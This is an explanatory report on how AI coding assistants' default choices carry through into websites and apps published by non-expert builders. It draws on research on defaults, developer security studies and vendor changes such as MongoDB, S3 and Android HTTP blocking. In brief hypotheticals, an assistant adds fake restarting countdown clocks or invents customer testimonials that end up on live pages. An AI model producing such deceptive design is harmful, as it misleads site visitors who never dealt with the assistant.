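# How AI coding assistants' defaults shape the software that non-experts publish

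## What is an assistant default, and how does it reach a published product?

AI coding assistants are programs, built on large language models, that write software from a description in ordinary language. The owner of a yoga studio can type "build a sign-up page for my yoga studio" and get back a working page with a form, some text about the classes and a database. The request leaves most of the details open, including who can read the names and email addresses in the database, whether the newsletter box under the form starts out ticked, and whether a visitor can close the page without signing up if it opens as a pop-up over the studio's website. The assistant has to choose an option for each of these details when the owner doesn't specify one, because the finished software has to handle them somehow.

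An assistant default is what an AI coding assistant usually does when the user's request leaves a choice open. In the older sense of the word, a default is a setting that applies unless somebody changes it, such as a newsletter box that is already ticked when visitors open a studio's website. The assistant default is the assistant's habit of ticking that box, or leaving it unticked, when it builds the site.

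Suppose the owner instead asks for a result, such as "get more people to sign up", without saying how to achieve it. The assistant might shorten the form, offer a free first class, or add a countdown clock that restarts whenever the page reloads. Whichever it picks is a goal-driven default. App-building services have begun to sell this way of working. Replit (2026), one of the larger services, launched Missions in November 2026, which accepts goals such as "win our first 10 paying enterprise customers". A group of AI agents (assistants that carry out many steps by themselves) then works out which buyers to approach and how. During setup, Missions asks the user what counts as a customer and what counts as success, and the user sets a budget and boundaries. An owner could use those boundaries to rule out fake countdown clocks, but would have to think of doing so beforehand.

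A platform default is a setting, template or standing instruction chosen by the app-building service rather than by the model or the owner. According to Axios' *AI vibe-coding apps leak sensitive data* (2026), some services made new apps public unless users manually switched them to private. A service can change a setting like that overnight without changing the model, and a new model can bring new assistant defaults even if the service's own settings stay the same. The studio owner can't tell from a ticked box whether it is a platform default or an assistant default.

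### Who builds software this way

Vibe coding means building software by describing it in ordinary language and accepting what the agent writes with little or no code review. *Understanding the (In)Security of Vibe-Coded Applications* (Deng, Fan and Meng, 2026) distinguishes it from AI-assisted programming, in which developers get help with code but remain responsible for design decisions and review. Many vibe coders are professionals in a hurry. In the literature review *Vibe Coding in Software Development* (2026), 78% of the sources that discuss who vibe coding is for describe it as a practice for novices or non-programmers, and 53% describe it as a way for experts to work faster, so many describe both. These percentages don't measure how many vibe coders are novices or experts.

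A non-expert builder is a person who publishes software without the training to judge its code or design. *Vibe Coding with Google AI Studio Case Study* (2026) describes a non-programmer who, during an online course in Google's AI tools, built an app for managing school trips that she and her colleagues needed. She worked in Romanian. The tool made significant mistakes, and she found and corrected bugs by testing. She had also written a specification before she started, which left fewer choices to the assistant than a prompt of a few words would have.

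Most of the figures for how many people do this come from the companies that sell the tools. According to Deng and colleagues, Lovable, a service on which users build apps by chatting, reported more than eight million users and over 100,000 new applications a day in early 2026. In July, JDN's *Fabian Hedin (Lovable)* (2026), an interview with the company's co-founder, put its total at 50 million projects. By November, users were creating 1.2 million new projects a week, or about 170,000 a day, and apps built on the service were getting more than a billion visits a month, according to Lovable's head of growth, Verna (2026), in *How did Lovable grow so fast?* Abdulhussein (2026), in *Inside Replit’s New Sandbox Engine, Part 1*, mentions hundreds of millions of projects on Replit, but this larger figure is less useful because Replit has run a coding service for nearly a decade, and people wrote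 code on it by hand long before agents did.

Lovable's *A first look at the build economy* (2026) reports that 80% of builders describe their roles as non-technical and nearly two-thirds come from outside the technology industry. The non-technical group seems to include founders and designers, some of whom can judge an interface well, so the share of non-expert builders is probably somewhat lower. Eight in ten builders intend to make money from what they build, which gives them a reason to ask an assistant for more sign-ups.

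Only some projects become public products. Deng and colleagues collected 9,041 open-source applications that Claude Code (Anthropic's coding agent) or Lovable had written almost entirely. Of the 8,695 that were web applications, 984, or 11.32%, were live on the public internet. If the same share held for Lovable's current output, the service would add roughly 136,000 public apps a week. This is only an order-of-magnitude guess, because the sample left out repositories with few commits or thin documentation, which probably raises the share, and included the work of Claude Code users, many of whom may be programmers with other ways of publishing.

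### From the request to the live page

*Interrogating Design Homogenization in Web Vibe Coding* (Shin, Lee and colleagues, 2026) divides the making of a vibe-coded website into six stages. It bases them on 13 academic papers, 50 sources such as blog posts and forum threads, and a week of trying out six tools. The paper is about design homogenization, the tendency of generated websites to look alike, but the stages work just as well for tracing how a ticked box or a badly protected database reaches a published website.

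The owner first chooses a service. The service surrounds its model with a harness, the software that gives the model tools, files, instructions and checks. The harness usually includes a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that the model receives before the owner's request. Two services that run the same model can therefore produce different sign-up pages. Choosing another service might prevent the ticked box, but it is hard to imagine anyone choosing a service for that reason.

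The prompt is the next stage, and the easiest one at which to remove a default. The owner can simply write "Leave the newsletter box unticked." But the owner has to know that there is a choice to make, and first prompts can be vague. Shin and colleagues give the example of "a playful website appealing to children." Of the six tools they tried, only Replit responded to a very short prompt by asking for a fuller specification. These products change quickly, so the others may ask more questions by now.

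The model then generates the page and decides whatever the owner left unspecified. The owner is just waiting at this point, so only the model or the harness can remove a default. For instance, a check could block the setup of a database that strangers can read, or the agent could stop and ask about the newsletter. The six tools differed in how much of their work they showed. ChatGPT Canvas produced the website and then a one-line overview, whereas Lovable gave a plan of several lines before the site and a description after it. Shin and colleagues regard such plans as passive because the user has little opportunity to respond. They want tools to pause and ask before building, which they call "productive friction".

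An owner who tries out the page in a preview will see the ticked box and the pop-up that will not close, though they may not mind them. But no screen shows the rule about who can read the database, so a page with an open database can look the same in a preview as a page with a secure one. Deng and colleagues cite an official vulnerability record from 2025, CVE-2025-48757, about the databases behind sites that Lovable had generated. The access rules were so weak that attackers could get at arbitrary user data without logging in.

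The next step, revision, is the one that repeats. The owner asks for a friendlier font or a bigger header, the agent rewrites the code, and the owner looks again. The agent can remove a default because the owner asks, or accidentally remove or add one while rewriting the form for another reason. Many users paste error messages into the chat for the agent to fix, which is a decent way to find things that break, but a ticked box doesn't cause an error. Shin and colleagues also found users describing code that had outgrown their understanding, and they cite research in which the first plausible design made it harder for people to explore others. They single out the prompt and the revisions as the two points where a creator is most likely to accept what the model proposes. This is a sensible reading of their sources, but they did not count how many defaults were added or removed.

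The last stage, publication, is optional, and the defaults in a project that stays private don't reach the public. Publishing is another chance to check the project, if the service runs a scan or the owner asks somebody knowledgeable to look. Owners can also publish without much thought. The security firm Red Access told Axios that it had found 380,000 publicly accessible apps and other assets built with tools from Lovable, Base44, Replit and Netlify, about 5,000 of which contained sensitive corporate data. Given the settings described above, some of the makers may not have known that they had published anything.

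Two probabilities describe how a default reaches a published product. One is retention, the probability that a feature in the agent's first draft is still in the published product. In an invented example, if 100 owners publish pages that started from a draft with a ticked box, and the box is still ticked on 70 of the live pages, retention is 70%. Retention will vary by feature, and it is probably higher for a database rule that nobody sees than for a pop-up that annoys the owner during testing.

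Builder addition is the probability that a feature missing from the first draft is in the published product because the builder wanted it. For example, an owner whose draft has an unticked newsletter box may see a ticked one on a competitor's site and ask for the same. If nearly every owner did that, the assistant's default would hardly matter, however high retention was. Pass-through, the extent to which a change in first drafts carries through to published products, therefore depends on both retention and builder addition.

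### What counts as deceptive design

The open database is a security problem. The ticked box and the pop-up that will not close are examples of deceptive design, interface design that impairs a user's informed choice for the provider's benefit. Here, the user is the studio's visitor and the provider is the studio. Deceptive design is also called manipulative design or dark patterns. The designer Harry Brignull coined "dark patterns" in 2010 and has since dropped the term in favour of "deceptive".

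Researchers disagree about whether a deceptive design has to be intentional. *Deceptive Patterns as a Sociotechnical Phenomenon* (Baroni, Puska and Pereira, 2026) uses intention to distinguish a deceptive pattern from an anti-pattern, a poor design that comes from ignorance or inexperience. *An Ontology of Dark Patterns Knowledge* (Gray, Santos and colleagues, 2024) describes dark patterns as design choices that subvert, impair or distort a user's ability to choose "regardless of the designer's intent". The difference matters for vibe coding because a studio owner who never noticed the ticked box intended nothing by it, and an intent test would also require deciding whether a language model can intend anything. The box might count as a beginner's mistake under the first definition, but it is a dark pattern under the second. The second definition is more workable here because it depends only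 on the page and its effect on the visitor, who ends up on the mailing list either way.

Gray and colleagues merged ten academic and regulatory lists of such practices into one hierarchy. It has five broad strategies at the top and 35 specific patterns at the bottom. Each strategy could turn up on the yoga studio's website:

| Strategy | How it works | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Obstruction | Makes a task harder than it needs to be | Members can open an account online but have no way to delete it |
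| Sneaking | Hides, disguises or delays important information | A joining fee first appears on the last page of the checkout |
| Interface interference | Favours some actions over others through the layout or settings | The newsletter box starts out ticked |
| Forced action | Demands something extra before the visitor can go on | The pop-up stays until the visitor enters an email address |
| Social engineering | Exploits cognitive biases and the wish to follow others | "Only 2 places left" appears above a half-empty class |

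"Deceptive" describes forced action only loosely, because the visitor can clearly see what the pop-up requires but has no way to avoid it.

Persuasive design is the wider category, covering any design meant to influence behaviour, honestly or deceptively. A large green button that reads "Book your first class" is acceptable persuasion. Presets aren't inherently deceptive either. Baroni and colleagues describe "Good Defaults", a standard design pattern in which a form is prefilled with the values most people would enter anyway. Whether a design is deceptive often depends on whether its claims are true, which makes generated pages hard to judge from a screenshot. In the ontology, a low-stock message counts as a dark pattern when the claim is misleading or false, so "Only 2 places left" is fine above a class with two places left. The definition for testimonials is similar. This creates a particular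 risk for generated pages, because an assistant drafting a page for a new studio has no real customer quotes to use. If it invents one and the owner publishes the page unchanged, the studio displays a false endorsement, even though its owner never decided to fake one.

A default in a published page affects visitors who never talked to the assistant and may not know that one was involved. This differs from a chatbot manipulating its own user, say by flattering the studio owner into buying a more expensive plan, where the person affected is the one talking to the AI.

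## Why do people keep defaults, and do beginners keep them more often?

Economists and psychologists studied defaults long before AI agents wrote web pages, mostly using forms with one answer already selected. The best-known field evidence comes from American pensions. In *The Power of Suggestion*, Brigitte Madrian and Dennis Shea (2001) studied a large company that began enrolling new employees in its 401(k), an employer-run retirement savings plan, unless they declined. Previously, employees had to sign up themselves. The plan included 86% of employees who joined the company after the change, compared with 49% of those who joined in the year before it. Most automatically enrolled employees also kept the preset contribution of 3% of pay, although they could choose another rate.

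The other standard example is organ donation. *The effectiveness of nudging* (Mertens, Herberz and colleagues, 2021) cites Eric Johnson and Daniel Goldstein's 2003 comparison of European countries. Between 4% and 28% of people counted as consenting in the four opt-in countries, where people have to register as donors, compared with more than 85% in every opt-out country, where everybody counts as a donor unless they object. Countries differ in many other ways, so Johnson and Goldstein also ran an online experiment with 161 people, in which changing a preset answer took one click. When the preset answer was no, 42% agreed to be donors, and when it was yes, 82% did. Among people who had to choose without a preset, 79% agreed, so the "no" preset seems to have held back many people who would otherwise have agreed.

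The terms introduced for the yoga studio's website also apply to these results. If the preset answer stands for the agent's first draft, retention in the online experiment was 82%, and builder addition corresponds to the 42% who switched from no to yes. Changing the preset from no to yes raised the share of "drafts" with a yes from 0% to 100%, so pass-through is the difference between 82% and 42%, or 0.40. The same subtraction gives 0.37 for the pension plan.

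### What happened after people accepted the default

Being enrolled in a pension plan does not guarantee a pension. In *Smaller than We Thought?*, Choi, Laibson and colleagues (2024) followed nine 401(k) plans over the longer run and estimated that automatic enrolment raises saving by 0.6% of income. The earlier estimate was 2.2%, according to InvestmentNews' *401(k) auto features don't help savings as much as thought, researchers find*. Employees change jobs, often before they are fully entitled to their employer's matching contributions, and many withdraw much of the money when they leave. Some plans also raise each employee's contribution on a preset schedule by default, but only 40% of the employees with this default accepted the first increase, and more opted out later.

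With organ donation, changing the default on a form also may not change the result. Max Planck Society's *Organ donation* describes a study of Argentina, Chile, Sweden, Uruguay and Wales, which found that switching to an opt-out rule did not increase donations from deceased donors. *Crowding out effects of opt-out defaults*, which covers countries that switched between 2000 and 2023, estimates an average increase of 7% in deceased donors, but the estimate is too imprecise to rule out no change. In most countries the family can still refuse, whatever is in the registry. Hospitals also need the staff and equipment to recover and transplant organs. The review *Does changing defaults save lives?* (2019) treats presumed consent as one influence among many.

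The research on defaults is most useful for judging whether the ticked box stays on a published website, which is the counterpart of registration. It is a weaker guide to how many visitors end up on the mailing list, or to what happens when an owner returns to the page month after month. The pension results suggest that a default's effect weakens when people have repeated chances to drop it, though an owner who never looks at the form again has no such chances.

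### How large the effect is on average

*When and why defaults influence decisions* (Jachimowicz, Duncan and colleagues, 2019) pooled 58 datasets, with 73,675 participants in total, that each compared opt-out and opt-in versions of a choice. The average effect was d = 0.68. Cohen's d is the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation, and by convention 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. In the 38 datasets with a yes-or-no outcome, preselecting an option raised its uptake by an average of 27 percentage points, which would be a pass-through of 0.27.

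The results vary widely around that average. Of the 58 results, 46 were positive and statistically significant, ten were not significant, and two were significantly negative. Chance accounts for only about 2% of the variation. Szaszi, Goldstein and colleagues (2025), in *Generalizability of choice architecture interventions*, describe a default that backfired: fewer patients turned up for a colonoscopy when they received a prescheduled appointment by post than when they had to arrange their own. They also report that researchers ran the same default experiment on 11 separate groups. The default worked in ten of them, but the effect ranged from about 0.2 to about 0.9.

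Defaults are one type of nudge, a change in how a choice is presented that leaves every option available. Whether nudges work at all has been disputed since Mertens and colleagues pooled more than 200 studies of them. They first reported an average effect of 0.45, later corrected to 0.43, and their original estimate for defaults alone was 0.62. Maier, Bartoš and colleagues reanalysed the same data in *No evidence for nudging after adjusting for publication bias* (2022). After adjusting for journals being more likely to publish studies of nudges that worked than of nudges that failed, they estimated the average effect of all nudges at 0.04.

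We can infer little about defaults from that figure, because Maier and colleagues give no separate estimate for them. Their closest result is for "structure" interventions, a category that includes defaults and other ways of arranging options. The average effect for that category fell from 0.58 to 0.12, with a plausible range from zero to 0.43, and they call the evidence undecided. When they kept only the most precise result from each study, the average was 0.23. In *No reason to expect large and consistent effects of nudge interventions*, Szaszi, Higney and colleagues (2022) also found averages close to zero for nudges as a whole, but they name defaults as an exception.

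The exception rests on the meta-analysis by Jachimowicz and colleagues, which used older, simpler checks for publication bias. Those checks suggested that, if anything, studies with larger effects were missing, but Jachimowicz and colleagues advise caution about that result because the studies vary so much. Replication Index's *What is the Effect of Nudging?* (2026) points out that the near-zero averages are also uncertain, because they assume that the true effects form a symmetrical bell curve. If that curve is centred near zero, many nudges must have backfired and gone unpublished. But the published results would look much the same if most nudges had small effects and a few had large ones. An analysis of only the positive results, without the bell-curve assumption, gave a corrected average of 0.37, with a range from 0.14 to 0.60.

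The evidence for defaults has held up better in this dispute than the evidence for most other nudges. Defaults usually work in the expected direction, with positive results in 46 of 58 cases. That count and the jump in pension enrolment would be hard to explain if the true average effect were zero. But the estimated average of 27 points is probably too high, because correcting for publication bias sharply lowered the average for nudges. Effects also vary too much for the average to predict the effect of any particular default well.

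### Effort, advice and ownership

Jachimowicz and colleagues tested three explanations for why people keep defaults. The first is effort, since keeping the preset option takes no work. The second is what they call endorsement, where people assume that whoever designed the form thinks the preset option is a good one. The third is endowment, where people feel they already own the preset option, so switching feels like a loss.

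Two coders rated how strongly each study's design was likely to trigger each cause. Effects were larger in studies rated higher for implied recommendation or sense of ownership, but the ratings for effort made no significant difference. This is weak evidence that effort is unimportant, because the ratings were rough and few of the experiments varied how hard it was to switch. Real policies vary it a lot. Chile, for example, once let people opt out of organ donation by ticking a box when they renewed an identity card, and later required a notarised statement. *A meta-analytic cognitive framework of nudge and sludge*, which pools studies of interventions that add or remove friction, found the largest average effect, 0.52, for those that worked through effort. But there was still a gap of 40 points in the donor experiment where one click changed the answer. Defaults seem to work even when switching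 takes little effort, and to work better when it takes more.

For a studio owner who has just received a finished sign-up page, asking the agent to untick the newsletter box takes a few seconds, so most of the effort is in finding out that a change is needed.

Implied recommendation probably matters more. The owner went to the agent because it can build web pages and they can't, so they might reasonably take a ticked box as the normal way to build a sign-up form. Jachimowicz and colleagues cite research in which defaults had less effect on people who distrusted whoever had set them. An owner who suspects the agent of copying pushy websites might therefore check the page more carefully.

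The studio's owner may also feel that the page is already theirs, because it carries the studio's name and photographs from the first draft and they ask for changes to it rather than choosing among several pages. Removing a countdown clock may then feel like giving up sign-ups, even if the clock has never produced any. All of this is inferred from how people fill in forms, and experiments on builders' reactions to AI output test it more directly.

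People can also keep a default because they don't know there was a choice, which none of the three causes covers. Everybody who fills in a donor form can see the question, but the owner of a finished page may not know that its database is open. The owner can then keep that setting even if effort, advice and attachment play no part. People could easily keep hidden defaults like this one more often than they kept any default in the experiments.

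Haste may strengthen the effect of defaults on the choices that owners do see. *The Limits of Defaults* (White and colleagues, 2021) reports four experiments, one with a nationally representative sample, in which defaults had more influence on people who had little time to decide. When people had longer, the effect was trivial or absent. An owner who wants a sign-up page live before tonight's class more closely resembles the hurried participants, although extra time would help only if the owner spent it on the relevant part of the page.

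### Comparing people by knowledge

If people treat defaults as advice, those who know least about a subject should follow them most. Mrkva, Posner and colleagues (2021), in *Do Nudges Reduce Disparities?*, tested this with field data on retirement decisions and several preregistered experiments (they published their plans before collecting the data). People with less knowledge of the subject, weaker numerical skills or lower socioeconomic status responded more strongly to a range of nudges, including defaults. Nudges towards a good option therefore narrowed the gap between them and everybody else, while nudges towards a bad one widened it. This is the best support for the claim that beginners keep defaults more often. However, the researchers measured knowledge rather than assigning it, so other things that go along with knowing less could explain some of the difference.

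Löfgren, Martinsson and colleagues (2012) tested a default on experienced people in *Are experienced people affected by a pre-set default option*. People registering for a conference of environmental economists could pay to offset the carbon emissions of their travel, and the researchers varied the preset answer. The preset had no significant effect on these participants, who had presumably thought about carbon offsets before. This fits the idea that expertise makes people less susceptible to defaults, but the experiment had no group of laypeople for comparison. The subject of the choice may also explain part of the result, since Jachimowicz and colleagues found some sign that defaults have weaker effects on environmental decisions.

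In both studies, whether people kept a default depended on how much they knew about that particular choice. A yoga teacher who can't read code and knows nothing about database rules may still know that her students hate pop-ups, and she needs no training to delete one. An experienced database engineer might understand the rules but not know what the customers dislike. Knowing that someone is a non-expert builder is therefore a better guide to which defaults they will keep than to how many.

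### Programmers who left the default in place

Experiments on password storage show how far expertise protects people who do write code. A website should store a "salted hash" of each user's password, never the readable text. The hash is the output of a one-way calculation that includes some random data, so a thief who copies the database can't easily recover the passwords. If the programmer leaves this out, users can still register and log in, and nothing on the screen changes.

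Naiakshina, Danilova and colleagues (2017), in *Why Do Developers Get Password Storage Wrong?*, asked 20 computer science students to write the registration code for a social network. They told half of the students to store the passwords securely and didn't mention security to the rest. Some students used a programming framework with a ready-made tool for secure storage, which they still had to choose to use, and the others used a framework that left them to write the protection themselves. None of the students who weren't told about security stored the passwords securely, even those who had the tool. The researchers later extended the study to 40 students and found the same result.

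Many of the students said they would have done better if they had been working for a company. For *"If you want, I can store the encrypted password"* (2019), Naiakshina and colleagues therefore hired 43 freelance developers online to do a similar job. Paid experience did not help much with password security. The freelancers did not reliably store passwords securely unless the researchers asked for it, and some of those who were asked used outdated methods or misunderstood what secure storage was.

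In *On Conducting Security Developer Studies with CS Students* (2020), Naiakshina and colleagues repeated the study with developers employed by German companies, who did better than both the students and the freelancers. Explicitly asking for security was the only thing that helped every group, and it helped significantly, but a non-expert is unlikely to include that request in their instructions.

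The freelancer study also offers a comparison for coding agents. A client who hires a freelancer to build a login page and says nothing about security is in much the same position as an owner who types a short prompt. The freelancer follows their usual habits, and the client can't see the result. Insecure defaults in agent-written code may be no worse than those in code the same owner would have bought from a freelancer, but one agent can repeat them across far more websites than one freelancer can.

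In *Comparing the Usability of Cryptographic APIs*, Acar, Backes and colleagues (2017) gave encryption tasks to 256 Python programmers recruited through GitHub, a site where programmers share code. Each programmer used one of five libraries, which are collections of ready-made code. Some libraries left many settings to the programmer, while others made most of the choices themselves. The simpler libraries prevented some insecure choices by removing the option to make them, but their safe defaults protected only the parts of a task that they covered. Several of these libraries had poor documentation or lacked features that the tasks needed, such as secure storage for keys, and programmers who ran into these gaps struggled to write secure code or even working code.

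In about 20% of the tasks where the code worked, the programmer wrongly believed it was secure. Working code falsely reassured these programmers, and a non-expert who judges a page by whether the form submits has few other ways to judge it.

*Security Developer Studies with GitHub Users* (Acar, Stransky and colleagues, 2017), a companion experiment with 307 GitHub users, found that participants with more years of experience wrote more secure code. Being a professional rather than a student made no significant difference, and neither did a background in security, although participants reported both themselves and some may have exaggerated. Everyone in these experiments could at least read the code, so the gap between a novice programmer and an expert may be much smaller than the gap between either of them and a studio owner who sees only the finished page.

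## What happened when software vendors changed a security default?

The password experiments used small tasks and software that would never have real users. When a vendor changes a default, the change applies to real products, and outsiders can count how many databases or apps remain exposed. These are platform defaults rather than assistant defaults, but they can help show how much published software changes when its defaults change. Judging that properly requires taking the same measurement before and after the change, and such comparisons are uncommon.

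### Databases that anyone could read

MongoDB is a database program that many web applications use to store their records. *Exposed MongoDB Databases*, a page by the security vendor Zondex, says that before version 2.6, a fresh installation accepted connections from every network it could reach, including the internet, and didn't ask for a password. If a developer installed it on a rented server without a firewall, any stranger who found the database could use it.

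In February 2015, students at Saarland University in Germany found nearly 40,000 MongoDB databases exposed on the internet, SecurityWeek reported. The students partly blamed the setup guides, which less experienced administrators could follow to the end without learning that they had to turn on access control. Later that year, *It's the Data, Stupid*, from Shodan, a search engine for internet-connected machines, estimated that databases without any login held 595.2 terabytes of data.

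With the safer default, MongoDB accepts connections only from programs on the same machine. The change arrived in stages, which is probably why accounts of the date differ. Many ready-made installation packages had it by early 2015, while Zondex dates the improved defaults to version 3.6, released in late 2017.

The early results were discouraging. In December 2015 Shodan's founder, John Matherly, found about 35,000 open databases holding 684.8 terabytes, and the number had risen over the previous few months. Many of them ran version 3.0, which had the safer setting. *Number of leaking MongoDB databases increasing* (Dissent, 2015) reported Matherly's conclusion that many people were changing the setting. Loeb (2015) suggested instead that people had upgraded the program and kept an old configuration file, and the counts are consistent with both explanations. In January 2017 attackers began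 wiping open databases and demanding ransoms. A headline listed in Rapid7's *The Ransomware Chronicles* (2017) gave the number of MongoDB victims as 27,000, and Rapid7 blamed default configurations that "tended to be wide open".

All these counts predate version 3.6, so they can't measure the effect of the final change. They are also totals rather than shares, and the total could rise as MongoDB gained users even if each new user was less likely to leave a database open. The case is consistent with a default effect, since an open default coincided with a great many open databases, but it has no usable before-and-after comparison.

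### A second lock on cloud storage

Amazon Web Services (AWS) rents out storage in units called buckets through a service named S3. AWS's *Heads-Up* explains that buckets were always private by default, although people often attribute this to a change AWS made in April 2023. But an owner could make a bucket public by getting a permission setting wrong. The 2023 change guarded against this by turning on Block Public Access for new buckets created by code. This setting rejects any attempt to grant public access until the owner turns it off. AWS had offered it since 2018 and already turned it on for buckets that people created through its website.

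Cable, Gregory and colleagues (2021), in *Stratosphere*, measured exposure before that extension with a program that guessed bucket names. They collected 2.1 million buckets from Amazon, Google and Alibaba. Of the buckets whose contents anyone could list, 10.6% held files with names that suggested sensitive data, such as database copies or private keys. Strangers could also read the permissions of many Amazon buckets, and 13% of the public buckets in that group let anyone add or delete files. Amazon buckets created or updated within the past year were on average four times as likely to have dangerous permissions as those from ten years earlier, and the share rose in 2020 despite the security features that AWS had launched in late 2018. Cable and colleagues suspect that the cause is Amazon's complicated permissions, which cover more than 100 possible actions, compared with 14 at Google.

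The best series for the years around the change comes from Datadog, which monitors cloud systems and publishes figures about its customers. *State of AWS Security* (2022) covers more than 600 organisations, and *State of Cloud Security* (2024) covers thousands and includes figures for the previous year. Datadog Security Labs (2025) adds another year for Azure, Microsoft's cloud service, which began blocking public access on new storage accounts in November 2023.

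| Share of storage units | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon: public | 2% | 1.5% | 1.48% | – |
| Amazon: public access blocked | – | 73% | 79% | – |
| Azure: public | – | 5% | 2.6% | 1.3% |
| Azure: public access blocked | – | – | 42% | 58% |

Amazon's change seems to have had little effect on the share of public buckets. The share fell from 2% before April 2023 to 1.5% after, but the first figure is rounded and comes from a smaller group of customers. The new default had little to prevent, because nearly all buckets were already private and some of the others were presumably public on purpose, for instance to host website images. Datadog also doesn't separate buckets by age, so a large improvement among new buckets could be hidden among the old ones.

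Azure's figures allow a before-and-after comparison. The share of public containers (Azure's name for buckets) nearly halved in the year after the change and halved again in the next, and Datadog attributes the growth in blocking to the new default. Greater awareness of leaks could explain part of the fall, although Amazon's share stayed flat from 2023 to 2024. The figures also don't show that anyone made an old container private. If five of 100 old containers are public, adding 92 private ones lowers the public share from 5% to 2.6% without any change to the old ones.

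A newer comparison concerns the keys that let software use a cloud company's AI models. Long-lived keys are risky because a thief can use them until somebody cancels them. Azure creates such keys automatically with each new AI resource, and 97% of organisations leave that behaviour unchanged, according to Datadog's *State of Cloud Security* (2026). On Amazon's equivalent service, Bedrock, 17% of organisations use long-lived keys. The two figures measure different things, since the Azure figure counts organisations that have a key available and the Amazon figure counts those that use one. They also cover two different companies' customers, and neither company changed its default.

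### Web pages that treat visitors' text as text

Web frameworks, the ready-made foundations on which programmers build websites, changed a default that most visitors never see. Suppose the yoga studio's website displays reviews. Its template, the page layout with gaps for content, contains this line:

```html
<p>{{ review }}</p>
```

The framework replaces the part in double braces with whatever a visitor wrote. A malicious visitor might submit this as a review:

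```html
<script>stealLogin()</script>
```

If the framework inserts the text unchanged, the next visitor's browser takes it for part of the page and runs it as a program. The program can then act as that visitor, for example by reading their bookings or changing their details. Security researchers call this cross-site scripting, or XSS. A framework that escapes output automatically replaces the angle brackets with codes before it sends the page:

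```html
<p>&lt;script&gt;stealLogin()&lt;/script&gt;</p>
```

The browser displays those codes as ordinary angle brackets. Readers see a strange review, and nothing runs.

Under the old default, programmers had to remember to escape the text everywhere it entered a page. A large application can have hundreds of these places, and missing one is enough to allow an attack. In *Developer Ecosystems for Software Safety*, Kern (2024) argues from Google's experience that training could not solve this, because even developers who understood the danger sometimes forgot to escape the text. About ten years before the paper, Google was finding tens of XSS flaws a year in each large, complex application such as Gmail.

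Google built automatic escaping into its internal frameworks, then restricted the functions that write to a page. These functions now accept only special types of value, such as SafeHtml, which only approved tools can produce. Checks reject any program that passes ordinary text to one of these functions. The number of XSS flaws has since fallen to the low single digits across all applications built on these frameworks, and nobody has ever reported one in the web interface of some large services, including Google Photos.

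The fall from tens per application to a handful across all of them is the largest improvement in any of these cases. But Kern gives rounded numbers rather than a yearly series, and Google had no comparison group of similar applications that kept the old tools. Google's programmers also had much less freedom to override the safe option than an ordinary default allows. *Safe Coding*, a later Google paper, describes how experts closely examine the few components that perform risky operations while automatic checks cover everything else. By contrast, a programmer using Django, a public framework for the Python language, can turn off escaping for a review by writing `{{ review|safe }}`. Google's result is therefore good before-and-after evidence for a default combined with enforcement, but it probably overstates what automatic escaping would achieve by itself.

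### Android's block on unencrypted traffic

Apps that use HTTP send data unencrypted, so somebody on the same Wi-Fi network may be able to read or alter it. HTTPS encrypts the connection. Android apps could originally use either. Android 9, released in August 2018, blocked HTTP by default for apps built for that version or later, but developers could allow it again. Google's app store, Google Play, required new apps to be built for Android 9 from August 2019, and updates to existing apps from November 2019.

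Oltrogge, Huaman and colleagues (2021), in *Why Eve and Mallory Still Love Android*, examined 1,335,322 free apps that had been updated since August 2016. Of these, 99,212 had their own network security settings file, which can loosen or tighten Android's rules. In 88,174 of them (88.87%), the settings made the app less secure than the defaults would have. Only 0.67% used the file for certificate pinning, an extra check that an app is talking to the right server. The researchers couldn't read 2,812 of the files because the apps' code was scrambled. Among the files they could read, about 91% weakened security.

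This is the main evidence against the idea that safe defaults are enough. But it covers only apps whose developers customised the settings, and just 7% of the apps had a settings file. Developers who are happy with the defaults have little reason to change them, so many of those who do will want to switch something off.

The better denominator is the 565,910 apps built for Android 9 or later, which all started with HTTP blocked. Of these, 84,060 (14.85%) allowed it again through the settings file. That share leaves out most of the overrides, because developers can also allow HTTP with a single line in the manifest, the file that describes an app to Android. According to another count in the same study, 174,369 apps did so. Together, the two counts come to 46% of apps, or 42% if they overlap as much as the published figures permit. So between 54% and 58% of apps kept the safe default. The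 headline figure of 89% makes the default look much weaker than it was.

In the same data, more than 99% of the 769,412 apps built for earlier versions, where HTTP was allowed by default, left it allowed. Among apps built for later versions, where it was blocked by default, between 42% and 46% allowed it. This gives a rough pass-through of 0.54 to 0.58, about twice the average for preselected options in the research on forms. The estimate compares two groups of apps rather than the same apps before and after the change, and developers who keep their apps up to date may be more careful in other ways.

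It also measures what apps are allowed to do, and many apps used HTTPS anyway. Oltrogge and colleagues installed 20 random apps that had re-enabled HTTP and found that 13 used it to send user data. Of another 20 chosen because they were likely to handle sensitive information, 11 used HTTP, and all 11 sent login details such as usernames or passwords over it. The default therefore probably affected actual traffic less than it affected permissions, but the overrides did leave some login details unencrypted. *Security and Privacy Assessment of U.S. and Non-U.S. Android E-Commerce Applications* (2025) found that allowing unencrypted traffic was still the most common fault in the network settings of the shopping apps it examined.

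### Why developers switch a safe default off

Suppose an app shows adverts that arrive over HTTP. When the developer rebuilds the app for Android 9, the adverts stop loading and an error message appears. If the developer allows HTTP everywhere, the error disappears and the adverts return, but nothing on the screen shows that the rest of the app has lost the same protection. The developer immediately sees the problem caused by the safe default, while the unsafe setting may harm someone else much later.

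Advertising companies sometimes supplied the override. MoPub, a code library for showing adverts, came with instructions to allow HTTP throughout the app, and Oltrogge and colleagues found the recommended settings in 1,609 apps. Those settings included a rule for the placeholder address "example.com", which none of the developers had changed. In *Towards HTTPS Everywhere on Android*, Possemato and Fratantonio (2020) likewise traced weak settings to copying from websites and to libraries that required them. Professionally built apps, including WhatsApp, YouTube and Gmail, also allowed HTTP.

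Some of the overrides were unnecessary. Oltrogge and colleagues checked the addresses for which developers had allowed HTTP and found that 8,935 apps could have used HTTPS. That is roughly a quarter of the apps they could check, the 34,000 or so that named specific addresses, so it doesn't support their conclusion that weakening the settings was "usually unnecessary". Many of the other developers may have needed HTTP because a server didn't offer encryption.

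The overrides were often broader than they needed to be. A developer can allow HTTP for one address and leave it blocked everywhere else. Among apps built for Android 9 or later, 57,123 had settings files that allowed HTTP for all addresses and 34,246 had files that allowed it for specific ones, with some doing both. Even more apps used the line in the manifest, which applies to every address. *Ember* (2026) describes a recent example, an encrypted messaging app that allows unencrypted traffic, probably because its connections to other phones need it. The app encrypts its messages itself, so they remain protected, but Android would not stop a feature added later from sending data unencrypted.

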